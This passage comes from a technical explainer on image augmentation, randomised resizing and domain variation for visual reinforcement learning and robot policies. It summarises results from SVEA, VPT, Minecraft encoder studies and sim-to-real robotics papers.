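y = r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(o′, a′)

loss = w₁ · [Q(o, a) − y]² + w₂ · [Q(g(o), a) − y]²

The target now stays the same whichever alteration the program draws, and the unaltered copy keeps the estimates stable. When an algorithm has a separate network for choosing actions, SVEA trains that network only on unaltered frames. The network still learns to tolerate alterations because it shares its image-processing layers with Q.

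These ideas are still in use. *Now You See That* (2026), on humanoid robots that walk using camera images, includes DrAC's kind of penalty among the extra training objectives it describes as essential for generalisation. *VIGOR* (2026) lists SVEA alongside newer approaches, including one that creates the altered frames with an image generator.

*Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* describes task-aware augmentation, which finds the pixels that matter to the task and alters only the others. This should help with a new background, but it looks unsuitable for changes of renderer. A new resizing routine changes the relevant pixels too, and in the recoloured Atari games the paddle and ball were what mattered.

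### When an alteration changes the right action

Augmentation assumes that altering a frame doesn't change the correct action, which is false for some alterations. If the program flips a frame from left to right, a tree on the left appears on the right, but the recorded action is still a left turn. *rQdia* (2025) gives the example of an agent rewarded for moving right, whose reward may be wrong if the picture is rotated.

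The flip is easy to fix by flipping the action too. When Amiranashvili and colleagues did this for their Minecraft agent, its average return rose from 28.8 to 49.7. Adding other changes to the flip brought little or no further gain. The return was 50.8 with altered sharpness, 47.8 with contrast, 42.0 with fewer colour levels, and 39.9 with brightness changes and blanked-out rectangles. They tested on ordinary frames, so the experiment doesn't show whether the colour changes made the agent more tolerant of a new renderer.

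Varying colour during training can also cause errors. In Minecraft, emerald ore has green specks and diamond ore has pale blue ones. A large enough hue shift turns one colour into the other, so a policy trained with such shifts is less likely to learn to use colour to tell the ores apart.

### The ranges used for VPT

Baker and colleagues augmented the video for the network that infers which keys a player pressed. They drew one random value for each setting:

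| Alteration | Range |
|---|---|
| Hue | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Saturation, brightness, contrast | 0.8 to 1.2 times the original |
| Rotation | −2 to 2 degrees |
| Size | 0.98 to 1.02 times the original |
| Shear (slanting the picture) | −2 to 2 degrees |
| Shift | −2 to 2 pixels each way |

The hue range is wide because PyTorch's scale sets the whole colour circle to 1. A shift of 0.2 is therefore 72 degrees, enough to change pure green to cyan or orange-yellow. The geometric changes are small. A rotation of 2 degrees moves the edge of a 128 by 128 frame by about 2 pixels.

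The program applied the same alteration values to all 128 frames of a video segment. This network infers mouse movements from how the picture moves between frames, so a sideways jump of 2 pixels would look like a turn of about 2 degrees. Baker and colleagues describe the main policy's training as similar apart from the source of its action labels, so the policy was probably trained with the same alterations.

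Drawing new values for every frame can work better for other policies. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested vision-language-action models and found that changing the background or camera position from frame to frame raised success on a real robot by about 3% to 8%.

None of the alterations in the table varies the resizing method, and they are a poor substitute for doing so. For example, the white vertical line can have the value 255 after OpenCV's bilinear shrink but 51 after area averaging, and the strongest reductions in brightness and contrast together lower 255 only to about 163. A small rotation may spread the line across two columns and dim it further. If the bilinear shrink skips the line altogether, no later alteration can restore it.

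### Randomising the resizing method

In 2021, Wang and colleagues proposed a remedy for image classifiers called mix training. At each training step, the program picks a resizing function at random from a set, resizes the images with it and updates the network. The same procedure works for choosing among JPEG decoders.

When trained on a mix of six functions, their ResNet-50 scored between 75.8% and 76.4% whichever of the six prepared the test images. The scores of the network trained only on Pillow's bilinear images varied by more than 4 points. That network did best on Pillow's bilinear images, where it beat the mixed-training network by 0.4 percentage points. Training only on OpenCV's bilinear images was nearly as consistent as training on the mix, with scores varying by less than 1.5 points. Every function in the test was also in the training mix, so the result doesn't show that the mixed-training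 network would do as well on images prepared by a seventh.

Ordinary augmentation does not seem to provide the same protection. *SysNoise* reports that several strong augmentation schemes designed for blur, noise and similar damage reduced the accuracy lost when the JPEG decoder changed, but increased the accuracy lost when the resizing function changed. Training on adversarial perturbations isn't an attractive substitute either. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a strong form made accuracy vary less between resizing functions, but accuracy on ordinary images was about 19 points lower than with a mild form.

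Nobody appears to have published a version of mix training for a policy. For a Minecraft agent, it could work like this:

1. Keep the training frames at 640 by 360, because the shrink to 128 by 128 can't be undone. This means storing about 14 times as many pixels.

2. At the start of each video segment or live episode, pick a resizing function at random. The set could include OpenCV's bilinear and area methods, Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, and different rules for the sampling position.

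3. Use that function for every frame of the segment, since real pipelines don't switch functions while they run.

4. Leave at least one function out of training and test the policy on it in the live game.

DrAC's penalty would be easy to add. The program could shrink the same large frame in two ways and penalise any difference between the policy's action probabilities for the two versions.

### Image encoders in Minecraft

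*Visual Encoders for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning in Modern Video Games* (Schäfer, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compares encoders, the networks that turn frames into the summary from which a policy chooses actions. In Minecraft, agents learned to imitate about 40 minutes of human play and were scored on how often they chopped a tree within a minute. In the shooting game Counter-Strike, they learned from 45 minutes of play and were scored on kills per minute. Some agents trained with VPT's alterations and some without. The table gives averages over three training runs, and each encoder's name includes its input width.

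| Encoder | Minecraft, unaltered | Minecraft, altered | Counter-Strike, unaltered | Counter-Strike, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet 128 | 12.7% | 10.0% | 0.4 | 17.4 |
| ResNet 256 | 10.0% | 6.7% | 1.2 | 11.4 |
| ViT Tiny (224) | 23.3% | 20.0% | 0.1 | 6.7 |
| ViT 128 | 19.0% | 20.3% | 2.6 | 7.3 |
| ViT 256 | 24.3% | 13.7% | 0.2 | 5.4 |

The same alterations greatly improved the results in Counter-Strike but mostly worsened them in Minecraft. A plausible reason is that the Counter-Strike recordings come from a single monotonous map, so the alterations added variety that the data lacked, while Minecraft's worlds already vary a lot.

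Schäfer and colleagues got their best Minecraft result, 32.0%, with a frozen DINOv2 encoder pretrained on real photographs. In Counter-Strike, though, every pretrained encoder did worse than the best encoder trained on the game itself.

They resized frames with linear interpolation for their own encoders and with bicubic interpolation for the pretrained ones, to match how those encoders had been trained. Each agent therefore played with the same resizing it had learned from. The scores show which encoders learn well from little data, but not which would keep working if the image pipeline changed.

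### Recent transfers from simulators to robots

Most of the current evidence on varied training comes from robots that train in a simulator and then work with a real camera. This move changes the observations much more than a new resizing routine does, and it also changes the physics.

In *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025), a humanoid robot learned to open doors from camera images. When trained with plain grey objects, it succeeded in 5% to 20% of attempts in scenes with unseen appearances, depending on the part of the task. Training with random solid colours and varied lighting raised this to 66–70%, and training with a full library of realistic materials and varied lighting raised it to 81–86%. Random colours and lighting therefore gave most of the improvement, even though solid colours look little like real doors.

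In *One Phase Is Enough*, Marangola, Bronars and colleagues (2026) trained robot-arm policies by reinforcement learning directly on simulated images. They varied lighting, textures, object appearance, friction and camera position, and pasted about 27,000 natural photographs into the background. They also matched the simulated camera's lens settings and crop to the real camera's, so their method combines variation with pipeline matching. A frozen DINOv3 encoder, a newer relative of DINOv2, processed the frames.

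They compared this with the more common two-phase method, in which a teacher policy first learns with access to the simulator's exact state and an image-based student then learns to copy the teacher. Both methods used the same encoder, network design and computing budget.

| Task | Direct, simulator | Direct, real robot | Two-phase, simulator | Two-phase, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 99.7% | 100% | 96.4% | 100% |
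| Push a T-shaped block into place | 99.3% | 76.7% | 93.6% | 30.0% |
| Insert a peg | 82.3% | 66.7% | 78.5% | 23.3% |

Each method had 30 real attempts on the two harder tasks, so gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance. Policies with similar scores in the simulator can evidently perform very differently with a real camera and real physics.

Marangola and colleagues also tested both methods in the simulator under conditions outside the training range, including images shifted by 24 pixels, heavier objects, new starting positions and pushes on the gripper. Direct training lost about 14% of its success rate on average, and the two-phase method lost about 42%. Only some of these changes affect the rendering, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the images.

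The choice of encoder mattered even more than the training method. On peg insertion, policies with two other frozen encoders each succeeded in about 73% of simulated attempts, close to DINOv3's 82%. On the real robot, they succeeded in 3.3% and 10.0% of attempts, while the DINOv3 policy succeeded in 66.7%. One of the two encoders had the same kind of pretraining as DINOv3 but a convolutional design. All three policies were trained on varied images, so variation in the simulator was not enough on its own.

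Augmentation also helps policies that learn from real recordings. *Augmentron* (2026) describes a test that replaced half of a set of real robot recordings with altered versions, keeping the amount of data and training the same. With 150 attempts per condition, the success rate rose from 66.7% to 76.7% in familiar conditions, from 50.7% to 67.3% in a changed workspace, and from 18.0% to 45.3% with distracting objects in view.

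### Which variations carry over

Training on one kind of variation gives limited protection against another. *VLK* (2026) reports results for a simulated humanoid tested with lighting and camera positions both changed. The robot walked successfully in 41% of attempts after training with no variation. Training with varied camera positions raised this only to 48%, while varied lighting raised it to 87% and varying both raised it to 90%.

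Hansen and colleagues found a similar pattern in the returns that agents estimate. They compared the estimates for original and altered frames in agents that had finished training with random shifts. Shifts still changed the estimates a little, while random filters, overlaid pictures and stronger geometric distortions changed them a lot.

Which variation matters most depends on the test. *VLK* points to lighting, whereas *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* reports the largest gains from varying the camera position and table height, with smaller gains from backgrounds, lighting and clutter. Table height changes the state as well as the picture. In both papers, varying everything together gave the best results.

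Comparisons on real robots are often too small to show which kinds of variation help. In *AffordSim* (2026), the strongest policy picked up a banana and put it on a plate in 5 of 10 attempts after training with full variation, 4 without varied lighting and 3 without varied backgrounds, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

The evidence mostly favours training on variations of whatever is likely to change in deployment. This is of limited help, because a developer who knew exactly what would change could usually make the training inputs match it. An encouraging exception is that training on solid colours can prepare a robot for real materials. For resizing, the classifier tests suggest that general-purpose augmentation doesn't protect against a change of resizing function, and that training has to include the functions themselves.

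### What variation costs

*ARSTAG* (2026) describes the clearest test of the trade-off. The experimenters trained robot policies to pick up a screw in simulation with several kinds of variation, removing one kind at a time. They then tested each policy on 40 new layouts, with and without the corresponding change.

| Variation removed from training | Test without that change: full training | Test without that change: removed | Test with that change: full training | Test with that change: removed |
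|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control delays and disturbances | 82.5% | 82.5% | 77.5% | 72.5% |
| Table and torso position | 72.5% | 87.5% | 77.5% | 70.0% |
| Background | 72.5% | 87.5% | 77.5% | 0.0% |

Training with varied backgrounds lowered the policy's score by 15 points when the background stayed the same, but prevented total failure when the background changed. The drop is less certain than the benefit, because 15 points is only six layouts. The drop may also depend on how much else the policy has to learn from the same data, since *Augmentron* reports a gain in familiar conditions.

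Training on altered frames also takes more computing time. *DeGuV* (2025) notes that they widen the range of inputs a policy has to learn, so the policy needs more experience to reach the same skill. Altering the frames itself adds time, and it lengthened training by 30% to 50% in Schäfer and colleagues' Minecraft experiments, depending on the encoder.

Varying the inputs can slow training much more when the encoder is frozen. With a frozen encoder, the program can run each recorded frame through the encoder once and store the result, which cut the time for 2,500 training steps with the largest DINOv2 from 280 minutes to under 5. Each stored result covers only one version of a frame, so applying new random alterations at every step would require running the encoder again and lose most of that saving.

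### Adapting after training

A developer can also leave training as it is and adjust the network once frames from the new pipeline arrive. TENT, a general method of this kind, changes some of the network's weights during use so that its predictions become more confident. It needs new images but not the correct answers for them.

TENT made small pipeline differences more harmful. *SysNoise* reports that a ResNet-50 lost 0.75 points on average when the resizing function changed, and 4.67 points when TENT was used to adapt to the change. For JPEG decoders, the loss grew from 0.98 to 4.81 points. The paper suggests that these shifts are too small for TENT, so adapting to them does more damage than the shifts themselves. TENT poses a further problem for policies, because a good policy often has reason to spread probability across several actions. Forcing VPT to concentrate that probability would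 push it towards always taking the most likely action, which can leave an agent stuck.

A smaller change is to adjust only the network's stored statistics. Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the responses in each layer using averages recorded during training. Those averages no longer fit when the images change. *Mix & Match* (2019) recomputes them for each new image size from a small number of training pictures, without changing any learned weights. This considerably improved networks trained on mixed sizes but did little for networks trained on one size. It can't help VPT, whose layers compute their averages from the current input instead of storing them.

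Adapting a policy to larger changes in its images requires some labelled examples. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues adapted a simulator-trained robot arm using 93 real images labelled with the target's position and 186 unlabelled ones. They trained a second network to tell whether the output of the arm's image-processing layers came from a real or simulated image, and trained those layers to make the two indistinguishable. The arm then reached its target in 97.8% of attempts, but the method wasn't enough without the labelled images.

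A developer who has kept the original large frames can produce labelled frames for a new resizing routine with very little work. The recorded actions are still correct, so the developer can shrink the old recordings with the new routine and continue training on them.
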